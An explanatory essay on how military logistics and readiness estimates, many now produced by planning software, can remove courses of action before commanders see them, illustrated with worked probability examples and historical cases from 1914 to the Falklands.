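# How Logistics and Readiness Software Limits the Options Military Commanders Consider

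## What are logistics and readiness estimates, and who uses them?

Logistics and readiness estimates are calculations that armed forces use to judge whether their equipment will work, how fast their units can move and how long their supplies will last. Workshop managers rely on them to decide which trucks to repair first, and headquarters rely on them to decide whether an attack, a reinforcement or an evacuation can go ahead. Staffs used to work them out by hand from printed tables, but databases and planning software now do most of the arithmetic.

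Almost all of these estimates answer one of three questions. The first is what works now, such as how many of a brigade's tanks can drive and shoot this morning. The second is what will work later, say in the third week of a campaign, after breakdowns, repairs and losses. The third is how much fuel, ammunition, spare parts, food and water the operation will consume. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Logistics* (2023), the main American doctrine manual on the subject, lists nine questions that a commander's logistics display should answer. Several are versions of these three, including where the munitions, fuel and repair parts that a particular plan depends on are, how ready the supply and maintenance units are, and when critical stocks will run out.

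The Joint Chiefs open their chapter on planning with a remark by General Alfred Gray, who led the Marine Corps from 1987 to 1991, that commanders must base their concepts of operations "on what they know they can do logistically". In a large force, commanders rely on their staff's calculations to know this, and the staff's information comes mostly from software.

### Rates, ratings and planning factors

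The most common measure of current equipment readiness is the mission capable rate, the share of time that an aircraft or vehicle can perform at least one of its missions. The full mission capable rate is the share of time it can perform all of them. A helicopter that can haul cargo by day but has no working night-flying equipment counts towards the first rate but not the second.

A change request to DPAS (2018), the Pentagon's property accounting system, gives the formula for a fleet's readiness rate. The hours vehicles spent out of action for maintenance or missing parts are divided by the hours available, and the result is subtracted from 100 per cent. Ten vehicles have 7,200 available hours in a thirty-day month, so if they lose 720 to repairs and 360 to missing parts, the rate is 85 per cent. The calculation omits any vehicle that is marked "NMC: NO" (NMC stands for "not mission capable")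 or is "non-accountable", so the rate depends on which vehicles are counted as well as on how many are broken. According to DPAS, senior leaders use the rate as a snapshot of the fleet's health.

A 2006 Department of Defense instruction tied the term "capable" to "an identified mission", so one aircraft could be capable for one job and not for another. The department's *Sustainment Health Metrics in Support of Materiel Availability* (2024) replaced that instruction. Its two leading measures are materiel availability and operational availability, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD Issues Directive on Reporting Sustainment Health Metrics* (2024). Analysts usually calculate the first over the whole inventory and the second over the equipment that units hold. The older mission capable rate is still used, for instance in *Military Readiness* (2026), Senate testimony from the Government Accountability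 Office, the audit body of the US Congress.

A readiness rating grades how far a whole unit has the people, equipment, supplies and training it needs for its missions. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCO 3000.11E*, an order on reporting equipment readiness, rates equipment in two ways. The "S" rating compares what a unit holds with what its missions require. The "R" rating is the share of equipment on hand that is not deadlined (too broken to use), regardless of how much the unit needs. A battalion that needs 100 trucks and holds 50, 5 of them deadlined, has an R rating of 90 per cent. That figure is misleading on its own because the battalion has only 45 working trucks.

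These grades are also used at much higher levels. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 7730.65* (2015), the Defense Readiness Reporting System combines assessments of whether units can perform their missions with data on the resources they hold. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness* lists that system alongside mission capable rates and a quarterly readiness report to Congress. So a fleet manager, a war planner and a legislator voting on the maintenance budget may all be using figures derived from the same entries, for quite different purposes.

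To estimate consumption, planners use planning factors, which are standard rates such as litres of fuel per vehicle per day or shells per gun per day. They multiply these rates by the size and length of an operation, which saves them from working out every journey and engagement. Each rate is based on assumptions about terrain, weather and the intensity of the fighting, and a planner who uses the rate also adopts those assumptions.

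### How a staff builds and tests a course of action

A course of action is one candidate plan that a staff develops and compares with others for a commander. American joint planning, which involves more than one service, produces these candidates during a seven-step process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* describes the process as recursive, since a problem that emerges late can send the staff back to an earlier step. Logisticians have work to do throughout the process.

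| Step | What the staff does | What the logisticians contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning initiation | Starts work when an authority sees a possible need for military force | Logistics supplements to the strategic guidance |
| 2. Mission analysis | Works out the problem and the purpose of the operation | A logistics staff estimate of what may help or hinder support |
| 3. Course of action development | Drafts several candidate plans | A sustainment concept for each, covering fuel, munitions, other supplies and transport |
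| 4. Analysis and wargaming | Plays each candidate through separately | A logistics feasibility analysis of each |
| 5. Comparison | Measures the candidates against the commander's criteria | If asked, a comparison of supportability and logistical risk |
| 6. Approval | Recommends one to the commander | The sustainment concept and feasibility analysis behind it |
| 7. Plan or order development | Writes the detailed plan | The logistics annex and a supportability analysis |

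The staff begins the logistics estimate at step 2 and refines it from there. It is the staff's calculation of what an operation needs, what will be available and where there will be shortfalls. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as including conclusions and recommendations about the feasibility of a specified course of action, so it contains advice as well as figures. The UK Ministry of Defence's joint logistics manual, *JDP 4-00* (2015), also has planners prepare a "logistic estimate" and a sustainability statement.

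Each candidate course of action must then pass five tests, according to a planning handbook from the Army War College, a Department of Defense school for senior officers. Staffs should reject any that fails one. A suitable course of action accomplishes the mission within the commander's guidance. A feasible one does so within the limits of time, space and resources. An acceptable one offers an advantage that justifies its cost and risk. Each candidate must also differ enough from the others to give a real choice, and it must be complete, specifying who, what, where, when, how and why.

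The feasibility test checks whether the available forces, supplies, transport and time are enough to carry out the course of action. Acceptability, another of the tests, is openly a matter of judgement, and the handbook has planners consider it from the commander's perspective. Feasibility looks more like a question of fact, such as whether there is enough fuel, so a staff can settle it without consulting the commander. Software has most of its influence over which options survive at this step.

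The staff applies the test at least twice. The check at step 3 is preliminary, though planners may declare a candidate infeasible there if resources are "obviously insufficient". The fuller check comes with the wargame at step 4, when the Joint Chiefs want logisticians to establish whether there was enough fuel and munitions, whether the game used realistic logistics constraints, and whether it inflicted losses on supply units as well as combat units. A plan can look well supplied if the game leaves out attacks on supply units. Planners must discard or modify a candidate that proves infeasible, and step 5 compares only the feasible ones.

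When a course of action fails at this stage, planners can ask for more transport or stocks, or rework the plan. The commander also has a say well before step 6. In the handbook's sequence, the staff briefs the commander at the end of step 3, and a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on sustainment urges staffs to raise logistical problems early so that they can get guidance. But the staff applies the validity tests before that briefing, so it can reject a course of action for missing a threshold in a logistics calculation before the commander hears of it.

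Joint doctrine sets four levels of planning detail. The lowest involves the least detail and concentrates on producing multiple courses of action. The highest requires a complete set of annexes and full time-phased force and deployment data (TPFDD), which lists the units and cargo to be moved, in what order, from where and by when. Commanders therefore have the most options when the logistics planning behind those options is roughest. In a crisis, the staff may also have to compress the logistics estimate.

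### From a mechanic's entry to a commander's decision

A hypothetical example shows how a readiness figure gets from a workshop to a headquarters. Suppose a US Army division is planning an advance that depends on a battalion of 60 fuel tankers, 45 of them fit to drive. A mechanic inspects one of the 45, finds a leaking brake line and takes it off the road. The fault goes into GCSS-Army (Global Combat Support System-Army), the Army's system of record for supply, maintenance and property. The battalion now has 44 working tankers, so the share of its fleet fit to drive falls from 75 to 73 per cent.

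Army Vantage, the Army's central data platform, combines readiness, supply and personnel data using software from the company Palantir. In Breaking Defense's *Border mission drives joint data sharing*, the Army's chief data officer, David Markowitz, says data from Vantage now flows into the Maven Smart System, also from Palantir. US Northern Command, the joint headquarters responsible for the American homeland, uses Maven. Many other joint commands have built a "logistics common operational picture", a shared display of stocks, units and movements, on Advana, a Pentagon-wide data platform.

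But the planner wants to know about the tenth day of the advance, and no database can have a record of it yet, so a model has to predict it. Suppose the model uses the usual rates of breakdown and repair to predict 42 working tankers on day ten. Each carries 18,000 litres and makes one round trip a day, so together they deliver 756,000 litres. The division has 1,000 vehicles, and the planning factor is 800 litres per vehicle per day, so it needs 800,000 litres. The tankers fall short by 44,000 litres, or 5.5 per cent.

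If the staff's rule is that the division must receive its whole daily requirement, that shortfall makes the course of action fail and a square on the display turns red. The same tankers are easily enough if the staff will accept 90 per cent for a few days. If the planner had used the day's count and required the full amount, the mechanic's single entry would have decided the result, because 45 tankers deliver 810,000 litres and 44 deliver 792,000.

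Three things went into that red square, and each can be wrong in a different way. One is the record, which is what somebody observed and entered. It can be late, mistaken or incomplete, and inspecting the truck is the way to correct it. GAO reports that the US Navy did not track how many of the sailors assigned to a ship were unavailable for duty because of illness or temporary work elsewhere, so a ship could look better manned in the data than it was at sea.

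The forecast is a calculation about the future, here the 42 tankers and the 800,000 litres. It can be wrong even when every record is right, if repair crews are slower in the field than in garrison or the planning factor came from a different kind of war. Checking it means comparing past forecasts with what happened.

The threshold is the rule that turns a quantity into a yes or no. Inspecting trucks or improving forecasts cannot show whether the right threshold is 100 per cent or 90 per cent. Someone has to decide how much risk to run, and that decision is close to the acceptability test that doctrine reserves for the commander's point of view. A commander who wants to challenge a result needs to know whether to question the equipment data, the forecast or the threshold, and a display that shows only a red square hides that information.

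### What the software is, and where the evidence comes from

Most of these systems are databases and formulas. Calculating the percentages above takes only subtraction and division, and much of the software that produces them is old. The Joint Chiefs count more than 500 business systems in the Department of Defense's registry, including finance and personnel systems as well as logistics and readiness ones, and they call the present logistics tools "flawed and incomplete". Some of these systems have recently added machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data. Maven grew out of a military intelligence AI project, but the readiness figures it receives from Vantage still start as entries that people make in records.

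Newer platforms have created duplication and confusion. Markowitz told Breaking Defense that duplicate analytics had helped raise Vantage usage by 40 per cent in twelve months, with a similar rise in cost, and that the spread of tools had left users unsure which one was the authoritative source. Two planners could then in good faith test the same course of action against different numbers.

The best public evidence on this is American, because US auditors publish detailed reports. GAO reports that the Army's CH-47F Chinook, its only heavy-lift helicopter, missed its mission capable goal in every fiscal year from 2015 to 2024. The C-130J transport aircraft met its goal in one of those ten years, and the B-2 bomber in four. A planner who assumed that the Chinook fleet would meet its goal would have counted on more helicopters than were available every year for a decade. GAO made nearly 200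 recommendations in the reports behind its 2026 testimony, and the department has not fully acted on more than 150 of them.

Public audits of this kind cover goals, maintenance and data quality. War plans and the drafts that staffs discarded are secret, so public evidence about faulty records is much stronger than public evidence about the courses of action those records helped to eliminate.

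## How can an estimate remove an option before a commander sees it?

Staffs discard infeasible courses of action early, and some forces instruct them not to show these to the commander. *AJP-5*, NATO's manual for planning operations, tells planners to adjust or reject any course of action that fails a viability test, and a rejected one should "not be presented to the commander". The manual measures feasibility against the resources "likely to be available", so the staff relies on a forecast. If the forecast is too low, the commander gets a shorter list with no sign that a workable option was removed.

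If the staff underestimates fuel stocks at the feasibility test, it may reject a workable plan before the commander sees it. The same error does less harm later, when the staff is comparing three plans that passed the test. The best plan may look worse than it is, but the commander still sees it and can ask why it scored badly.

### How a low figure shortens the list

An estimate can remove an option before anyone drafts a plan. Planners see readiness and supply figures during mission analysis, and a planner who believes a squadron can put up only ten jets is unlikely to sketch an operation that needs thirteen. Because there is no rejected draft to find, this is probably the hardest form of exclusion to trace.

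The drafts that planners do write then go through the validity tests. Later in the process, NATO has experts estimate how quickly the main forces can deploy, "based on their assumed readiness" and on the capacity of the transport network. Courses of action that pass the tests must also satisfy criteria that the commander sets, which may include logistical supportability, according to the Marine Corps University training module *COA War Game*. A pessimistic supply figure can therefore count against the same plan twice. A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that when a staff does not know the planning steps well, its early errors become "increasingly problematic as planning continues".

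When a situation requires immediate action, NATO allows a commander to direct the staff to develop only one course of action. Any option the estimate rules out at the start is then never compared with another.

### Two errors, one of them hard to see

When staff test whether a course of action is feasible, they can wrongly admit one that the force could not support or wrongly exclude one that it could have carried out.

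When an estimate wrongly admits an option, the mistake tends to become apparent because somebody tries the option. The American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980 ended after three of its eight helicopters broke down, leaving one fewer than the six planners judged necessary, according to a press report of the time, *‘Bad luck’ foiled rescue attempt*. Even then the lesson was disputable, because the official review concluded that the mission had been risky but had a good chance of success, and such plans sometimes fail. But the failure was visible, and a panel of admirals and generals investigated it.

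Nobody investigates an operation that never took place. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Judges learn whether defendants they release on bail reoffend, but not whether those they keep in jail would have. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine back to 1983, in which doctors who confirm a disease only in patients they select for a definitive test can misjudge how accurate their diagnoses are. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the version that most resembles a feasibility test. A model scores each case, and the decision-maker accepts only cases that reach a threshold and sees outcomes only for those.

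The data are not only incomplete but also biased in one direction. Organisation theorists call this the hot stove effect, after the title of a 2001 paper by Denrell and March. People who overestimate something try it again and learn they were wrong, while people who underestimate it avoid it and keep underestimating it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that the bias persists even when a bad first impression only reduces the number of later trials. In its example, the true average payoff is zero and the standard deviation is one. A learner tries something twice, then ten more times if the first results average above zero, but only once more if they average below. The learner's final average is expected to be −0.141, and about 59 per cent of learners finish below zero.

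Ten new results shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while a single new result shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. The learners make no reasoning error, since each just averages the results they saw. Denrell also found that ideal Bayesian learners, who weigh evidence by its quantity, are right on average, but most still end up too pessimistic.

Planning staffs have an advantage over these learners because their planning factors draw on exercises and test ranges as well as on operations that commanders approved. Their disadvantage is that large operations are rare. Denrell's bias fades as trials accumulate, and a squadron flies enough daily sorties for that to happen, but an army makes very few opposed river crossings. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, modelled a harsher setting in which each acceptance sharpens the decision-maker's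 information and each rejection returns it to a baseline. A staff may be close to that case if its experienced people move on and it has not attempted a type of operation for years.

### A squadron of 24 jets

The figures in this example are invented. A squadron has 24 jets, and each is available on a given day with probability 0.65. A mission needs 13. If the jets fail independently of one another, the number available follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of having enough is

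P(13 or more) = Σ C(24, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(24−k), summed from k = 13 to 24 = 0.906.

So the squadron can fly the mission on about 91 days in 100. If the maintenance software wrongly lists one serviceable jet in ten as unfit to fly, each jet shows as available with probability 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585, and the same calculation gives a 0.740 chance of having enough jets. The error lowers the average number of jets listed as available by about one and a half, and lowers the calculated chance of having enough by more than 16 percentage points. If the staff requires an 80 per cent chance, it drops the mission. A squadron willing to fly the wrongly grounded jets, as some F-35 units have been, would still have a 91 per cent chance.

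The staff may adjust the plan instead of dropping it. With 12 jets, the software's figures give an 85 per cent chance, which passes. The commander then sees a 12-jet mission, perhaps with one target fewer, and has no reason to suspect that a larger one was possible. Excluding an option this way may be more common than dropping a plan entirely, since NATO offers adjustment as the alternative to rejection.

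All of this assumes that the jets fail independently, but often they do not, because a parts shortage or a bad batch of fuel can affect the whole flight line. Suppose each jet is available with probability 0.8 on half of all days, and with probability 0.5 on the other half, when a part is short. Average availability is still 65 per cent, but the chance of having 13 jets is 99.9 per cent on days without a shortage and 41.9 per cent on days with one, or 71 per cent overall. A planner who assumed independence would report 91 per cent and pass a mission that should have failed under the staff's rule.

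Shared causes can also make it more likely that a squadron has enough jets. For a larger mission that needs 18, the chance is 21 per cent if each jet's availability is independent of the others, but 41 per cent overall for the squadron with good and bad days. On a good day the chance is 81 per cent, so the mission would pass the rule if the commander could wait for one. A staff working from the average would never offer that choice.

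The software's mistakes can also share a cause. If it wrongly grounded the entire squadron on one random day in ten and made no mistakes on the other days, it would ground as many serviceable jets on average as before. The chance of having 13 jets would then be 0.9 × 0.906, or 81.5 per cent, and the mission would remain an option.

| Invented case, 13 jets needed | Chance of having them | Under an 80 per cent rule |
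|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, correct records | 90.6% | Kept |
| One serviceable jet in ten wrongly grounded | 74.0% | Deleted |
| Whole squadron wrongly grounded one day in ten | 81.5% | Kept |
| Half of days at 0.8 availability, half at 0.5 | 70.9% | Deleted |

### Padding and hidden ranges

Caution can have the same effect as bad data. Suppose a staff calculates a fuel requirement by multiplying five planning factors: the number of vehicles, the distance each covers in a day, litres per kilometre, the number of days, and an allowance for losses. A different officer supplies each figure and adds 20 per cent to be safe. The result is 1.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.49, times the unpadded requirement. If the operation needs 400,000 litres, the staff will ask for about 995,000, and a force that holds 800,000 litres, twice what it needs, will fail the fuel test.

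Each officer could defend adding 20 per cent. If that margin covers all but the worst one case in six for a single factor, and the errors are independent and bell-shaped in proportional terms, the multiplied total covers all but about the worst one case in eighty. Nobody chose that level of caution. Covering all but the worst one case in six for the total would take a margin of about 50 per cent, but the staff has added 149 per cent. If deep mud raised all five factors together, however, the total would need the full 149 per cent to cover all but the worst one case in six. To judge whether a padded requirement is excessive, a commander has to know how much each officer added and whether the factors tend to go wrong at the same time.

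A single figure also hides how far the actual number may differ from it. In the squadron example, the mission needs 13 jets. With correct records, an average of 15.6 are available, but on about nine days in ten the actual number could be anywhere from 12 to 19. The software's wrongful groundings lower the average to 14. Using the same records, a staff that checked the average would keep the mission, while a staff that required an 80 per cent chance of having enough jets would delete it.

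The 0.65 rate is itself an estimate, perhaps from a few months of data. If the true rate were 0.60, the chance of having at least 13 jets would be 79 per cent, and if it were 0.70, it would be 97 per cent. The mission would fail the rule at 0.60 and pass easily at 0.70, even though the two rates are fairly close.

### The case for estimates

Staffs still have good reason to make these calculations. Armies that outrun their fuel lose people and equipment, and the arithmetic that prevents this takes little effort. A staff cannot develop every idea in full, and a commander with a few hours to decide cannot read twenty plans of which fifteen are impossible. The ideas have to be filtered somehow, and comparing supplies with needs is a better way to do it than going by rank or enthusiasm.

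The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. Wrongly admitting an operation can leave a force stranded, whereas wrongly excluding one often means only that the commander takes the next best plan, so it can be right to set the filter cautiously and accept some wrongful exclusions. If success would gain G compared with not going, and failure would lose L, going is worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds L / (L + G). The 80 per cent rule is therefore exactly right when failure is four times as bad as success is good. A fixed rule doesn't account for changes in that ratio. When staying put is itself dangerous, failure is a smaller loss by comparison, and a mission with a 74 per cent chance of success is worth flying if failure is less than about 2.8 times as bad as success is good.

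Defenders of the software can also point out that staff judgement was never transparent. A logistics officer who told a general in 1943 that something could not be done might have been relying on a formula, a memory of a bad winter or a dislike of the plan. Software has the advantage of applying the same rule every time, and if someone keeps the inputs, anyone with access can rerun the calculation.

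Commanders can overrule the result of an estimate. Under NATO's procedure, the commander reviews the tentative courses of action before the staff develops them in detail, and may add or modify any of them. The commander may also order a new one at the final decision. The manual encourages "originality and imagination" in drafting, and says that a wargame's results neither validate nor invalidate a plan. The commander's authority to change the options helps when he or she already has the missing one in mind, but it helps less if the commander never thought of it. There may also be no time to develop a new plan ordered at the final briefing.

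Both sides can accept the feasibility test, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. They can still differ over whether a staff should list, in the commander's briefing, the plans it dropped and the figure that ruled out each one. The list would take a line or two for each rejected plan.

### What would show that an estimate constrained a decision

Many plans fail for several reasons at once, so a complaint that the software ruled out an option proves little by itself. Good evidence would begin with a record made at the time, showing the course of action, the figure that led to its rejection and the threshold it missed. Someone would then have to rerun the test with corrected figures and show that the plan passes and would also have passed the tests for suitability and acceptability. It would also help to know whether the commander had heard of the idea another way and rejected it,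 in which case the estimate removed nothing the commander wanted.

Showing that an estimate wrongly excluded an option requires an outcome from someone who did not apply the same rule. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds a statistical method on the idea that a person rejected by one decision-maker, whose outcome is therefore unknown, might have been accepted by another. The military equivalent would be two headquarters with similar forces but different thresholds, or an ally that went ahead with the kind of operation another staff had dropped.

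Commanders have flown jets that the software had listed as unfit, and those flights provide the same kind of evidence. But commanders presumably overrule the software when a jet looks sound to them, so the flights that went well would exaggerate how often the software is wrong about the other jets it lists as unfit.

An experiment would avoid that problem. Two staffs of similar experience could plan the same exercise, one with accurate readiness figures and the other with figures lowered by a tenth, and an observer could compare the courses of action each proposed to its commander. If both staffs proposed the same ones, there would be much less reason to worry about lost options, at least for errors of that size. If the staff with the lowered figures proposed fewer or smaller plans, the difference would measure what the estimate had removed.

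## When have logistics estimates set the limits of a campaign, and were they right?

Enough papers and memoirs survive from four campaigns to compare what logisticians calculated with what happened, though this evidence is rougher than an experiment would provide. Staffs did most of the arithmetic by hand, but like staffs with software, they had to count what they had, forecast what they would use and decide how much risk to accept.

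### The German railway timetable, August 1914

By 1914 the railway section of the German General Staff had worked out, train by train, how to carry the army to its starting positions. One army corps needed about 140 trains, which ran ten minutes apart and so filled a line for almost a full day. Barbara Tuchman, quoted on the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), counted 11,000 trains in the deployment. A wider count of the first twenty days of mobilisation gives 20,800 trains for about 2.07 million men. The officers renewed this schedule each year and built it around an attack on France. They also had a plan for deploying mainly against Russia, but dropped it in April 1913.

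Kaiser Wilhelm II signed the mobilisation order on 1 August 1914. *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, published by German History in Documents and Images, refers the army and navy to the existing mobilisation plans. That afternoon a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war. According to HistoryNet, Wilhelm wanted to march the whole army east, but Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, answered that this was impossible because the deployment of millions could not be improvised. The result, he said, would be a "disorganized mob" with no arrangements for supply. Wilhelm replied that Moltke's uncle, who had led the Prussian army to victory over France in 1870, would have given him a different answer.

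Nobody tested Moltke's claim, because the telegram rested on a misunderstanding. London cleared it up the same night, and Wilhelm let the deployment go ahead. The army went west and failed to defeat France.

After the war Hermann von Staab, a general who had headed the railway section, published a book to prove Moltke wrong. He calculated that the railways could have carried four of the seven German armies east by 15 August, leaving three to defend the west. Staab had his section's reputation to protect, and his schedule was also only a calculation. Wilhelm, moreover, had asked about sending the whole army east. Moltke may have been right that this was impossible, but his answer also ruled out a partial move that nobody in the room had proposed. The staff had caused some of the rigidity itself, because it had stopped maintaining the eastern plan sixteen months before Wilhelm asked.

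Historians also disagree about how much the timetable mattered. A. J. P. Taylor popularised the idea that railway schedules dragged governments into the war. Herwig (2020), in *Let Slip the Dogs of War*, rejects this, arguing that no government deciding for war in 1914 mentioned an inexorable timetable, even in passing, and that deployment plans took over only after civilian leaders had chosen war. The scene with the Kaiser fits his account, because it took place after Germany had ordered mobilisation. The timetable limited which war Germany could fight, but there is much less evidence that it led Germany to go to war.

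### German supply estimates for the Soviet Union, 1941

In December 1940 Hitler ordered preparations for an invasion of the Soviet Union. The ultimate goal was a 1,860-mile front from Archangel to the Caspian Sea, according to *The Army High Command's Plan for Operation Barbarossa* (German History in Documents and Images).

The army's quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, had by then estimated that he would have fuel for an advance of roughly 700 to 800 kilometres, and food and ammunition for about the first twenty days. Moscow was about 1,000 kilometres from the border. General Friedrich Paulus directed a series of German staff exercises, which the U.S. Army (1955) dates to November and December 1940, and concluded that the armies would have to stop for about three weeks near the Dnieper river and Smolensk to rest and refill their depots.

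Transport limited the campaign as much as stocks did. Soviet railway tracks were wider than German ones, so most supplies had to go by truck until engineers had moved the rails. Trucks deliver less per day the farther they drive. Suppose a fleet can lift 20,000 tons, covers 200 kilometres a day and needs one day per trip to load and unload. At 300 kilometres from the railhead, a round trip takes four days and the fleet delivers 5,000 tons a day. At 700 kilometres, the trip takes eight days and the fleet delivers 2,500 tons a day, before subtracting the fuel the trucks burn. These figures are illustrative, but Wagner's staff faced the same relation between distance and tonnage.

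So the estimate left room for a campaign in two stages but was a reason against a single rush to Moscow. The army's leaders never refuted it. They assumed they would destroy the Red Army west of the Dvina and Dnieper rivers, within supply range, so the second stage would need little ammunition and a pause would do no harm. Martin van Creveld, whose *Supplying War* (1977) is the best-known history of military logistics, wrote that the General Staff persuaded itself its original calculations had been too cautious. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site that draws on van Creveld, each of the three army groups had only one railway line to supply its advance.

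General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economic office, was one of the doubters. He warned early in 1941 that vehicle fuel would last about two months of fighting. But in the memorandum he finished in February, he focused on the grain and raw materials Germany would gain.

The German armies reached Smolensk in mid-July, roughly where they would need to stop according to the calculation. Farther north, *1941 USSR's railway system*, from Weapons and Warfare, reports that motorised units covered 200 miles in five days before supply trucks became entangled with marching infantry. The leading tanks were within eighty miles of Leningrad by 10 July but could not launch an all-out attack. The assumption about the Red Army was also wrong. In August Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.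 The drive on Moscow began only in October and stopped outside the city in December.

The historian Russell Stolfi, quoted in a forum thread called *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, disputes that supply ruled out an earlier attack. He points out that German engineers had converted the railway as far as Smolensk before the end of July, and argues that it could have supported an offensive towards Moscow before the middle of August. He thinks the real mistake was Hitler's decision to send tanks south to Kiev instead. The rail conversion is a fair objection to treating the supply limit as absolute. It is weaker evidence that Germany could have won, because a converted track carries few trains until it also has working stations, signals and locomotives, and because taking Moscow might not have ended the war.

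Wagner's estimate of how far the first advance could go was quite accurate, so even if Stolfi is right, a bad logistics estimate did not cause the German error. Wagner's superiors accepted his figure, then chose to forecast that the enemy would collapse before the limit mattered. A supply estimate depends on an estimate of how long the fighting will last, and in 1941 people adjusted that second estimate to suit the plan.

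### From Normandy to the German border, 1944

Allied planners for the invasion of France drew phase lines, which marked where they expected the front to be a given number of days after the D-Day landings on 6 June. The lines were estimates rather than orders, and logisticians used them to decide when to open ports, lay pipelines and build depots. The Allies planned to reach the Seine after 90 days, then pause for about a month to build up a base before attacking again.

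| Position | Planned day | Actual day |
|---|---|---|
| Lines expected in the third week | D+15 to D+20 | About D+49 (25 July) |
| The Seine | D+90 | D+79 (24 August) |
| Near the German border | About D+350 | D+98 (12 September) |

For seven weeks after D-Day the Allied armies were far behind schedule, but they later completed in 19 days an advance planned to take 260. This brought them to the line they were due to reach on D+350, which would have been 22 May 1945, two weeks after Germany surrendered.

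In August commanders chose not to stop at the Seine, and supplies could not keep up. A division in combat, with its share of supporting troops, used very roughly 650 to 750 tons a day, so 28 divisions needed about 20,000 tons. The ports and beaches were unloading more than that, but at the end of August over 90 per cent of the supplies in France still lay near the landing beaches. The Red Ball Express, a one-way truck route for supplies, delivered 12,342 tons on 29 August with nearly 6,000 vehicles. It averaged about 5,000 tons a day over its twelve weeks. On 30 August General George Patton's Third Army received 32,000 gallons of petrol, when it normally needed 400,000 a day.

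Van Creveld thinks the logisticians were much too timid. In his account, they had declared the pursuit impossible, and the Allies succeeded as much by disregarding their plans as by following them. There is good evidence for this. Planners had estimated they could support about twelve American divisions in an attack beyond the Seine by D+120. By mid-September, around D+100, about sixteen were fighting far beyond it. A staff that had treated the early estimate as a feasibility test would have wrongly ruled out the pursuit across France.

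But the planners and the generals meant different things by "support". The planners meant supplying armies that had reserves and could keep attacking for months. In September the armies had almost no reserves, and three newly landed divisions were stuck in Normandy because other units had taken their trucks. *The Tyranny of Logistics*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, attributes the halt in mid-September partly to German resistance and partly to supply shortages. Late that month, the shortages led Eisenhower to stop attacking on much of the front. The estimate was therefore badly wrong about how far the armies could go, but more accurate about how long they could keep going without a pause.

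The charge of timidity also fits poorly with what planners did about trucks. The US Army's Transportation Corps asked for about 240 truck companies, and the theatre headquarters approved 160. This optimistic allowance looked reasonable because planners expected a slow advance, which would have given engineers time to rebuild the railways behind the front. Van Creveld could fairly reply that this still counts against the planners, because they planned for only one speed. Approving more trucks as a precaution would have made a faster advance possible.

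How the Allies should have used the supplies they had is a separate dispute. The British commander, Bernard Montgomery, wanted to put most of them behind a single thrust into northern Germany. Eisenhower decided to bring his forces up to the Rhine along its whole length first. Ruppenthal, in *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy*, judged that perhaps no other decision by the supreme commander had provoked more argument. Eisenhower's planners found that a drive on Berlin might be possible if they immobilised whole American divisions and used their trucks, so their estimates did not quite rule out Montgomery's option. It had political as well as logistical drawbacks, since it would have halted American armies to supply a mostly British advance.

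Van Creveld made his own calculations for a shorter advance to the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and concluded that there was enough transport. But he doubted that such a cautious supply organisation would have made the effort, so he did not regard Montgomery's plan for a single thrust as a real alternative. Readers sometimes mistakenly cite him as having shown that the plan would have worked.

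Roberson (2018) argues instead, in *The Quandary of Allied Logistics from D-Day to the Rhine*, that the war might have ended sooner if the Allies had put the port of Antwerp ahead of Market Garden, the failed airborne operation in the Netherlands. The Allies captured Antwerp's docks on 4 September, but German troops held the river approaches, and the first convoy did not arrive until 28 November. The soldier and historian Trevor Dupuy, quoted on the blog Military Analysis (2010), held that supply problems and the resulting decisions saved Germany from complete defeat in 1944, though he called the controversy unresolved.

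### Could Britain retake the Falklands, 1982?

Seven months before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Implications of Argentine Action Against the Falkland Islands* (1981) assessed how Britain could respond to an invasion. The islands were nearly 8,000 miles from Britain and about 400 from the nearest Argentine bases. The nearest airfield Britain could use was on Ascension Island, almost 3,500 miles away. Only one type of Royal Air Force transport could fly that far and land on the short runway at Port Stanley, the islands' capital. It could bring at most thirty lightly equipped men and could not carry enough fuel to return.

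Any response therefore had to go by sea, with a passage of about twenty days and a total time of a month or more. To deter a full invasion, the officials specified an aircraft carrier, four destroyers or frigates, supply ships and up to a brigade of troops. They wrote that if this force arrived to find the islands already occupied, there could be "no certainty" that it could retake them, and that the logistic problems would be "formidable". *Re-taking Falklands "barely militarily viable"* (Briley, 2005) reports from the British official history that other defence staff reached the verdict in its title in 1981.

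This advice had been the same for years. *The Falklands War* (Dorman, Kandiah and Staerck, 2005) transcribes a meeting of former ministers and commanders at which one participant recalled that politicians had been told since about 1974 that there was nothing they could really do after an invasion. He added that nobody had developed a plan for one, because an estimate had ruled out a response so early that no staff drafted it.

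The option of recapturing the Falklands reopened almost by accident on 31 March 1982. Admiral Henry Leach, the head of the Royal Navy, returned to his office that day to find two briefs. Intelligence staff expected an invasion within days, while his own naval staff advised doing nothing because the navy was overcommitted. He went to find the defence secretary, John Nott, and ended up in the prime minister's room. Margaret Thatcher asked him whether Britain could recapture the islands. Leach said it could, at high risk, and it should. He left after midnight with permission to assemble a task force, and he later called his presence there "entirely fortuitous".

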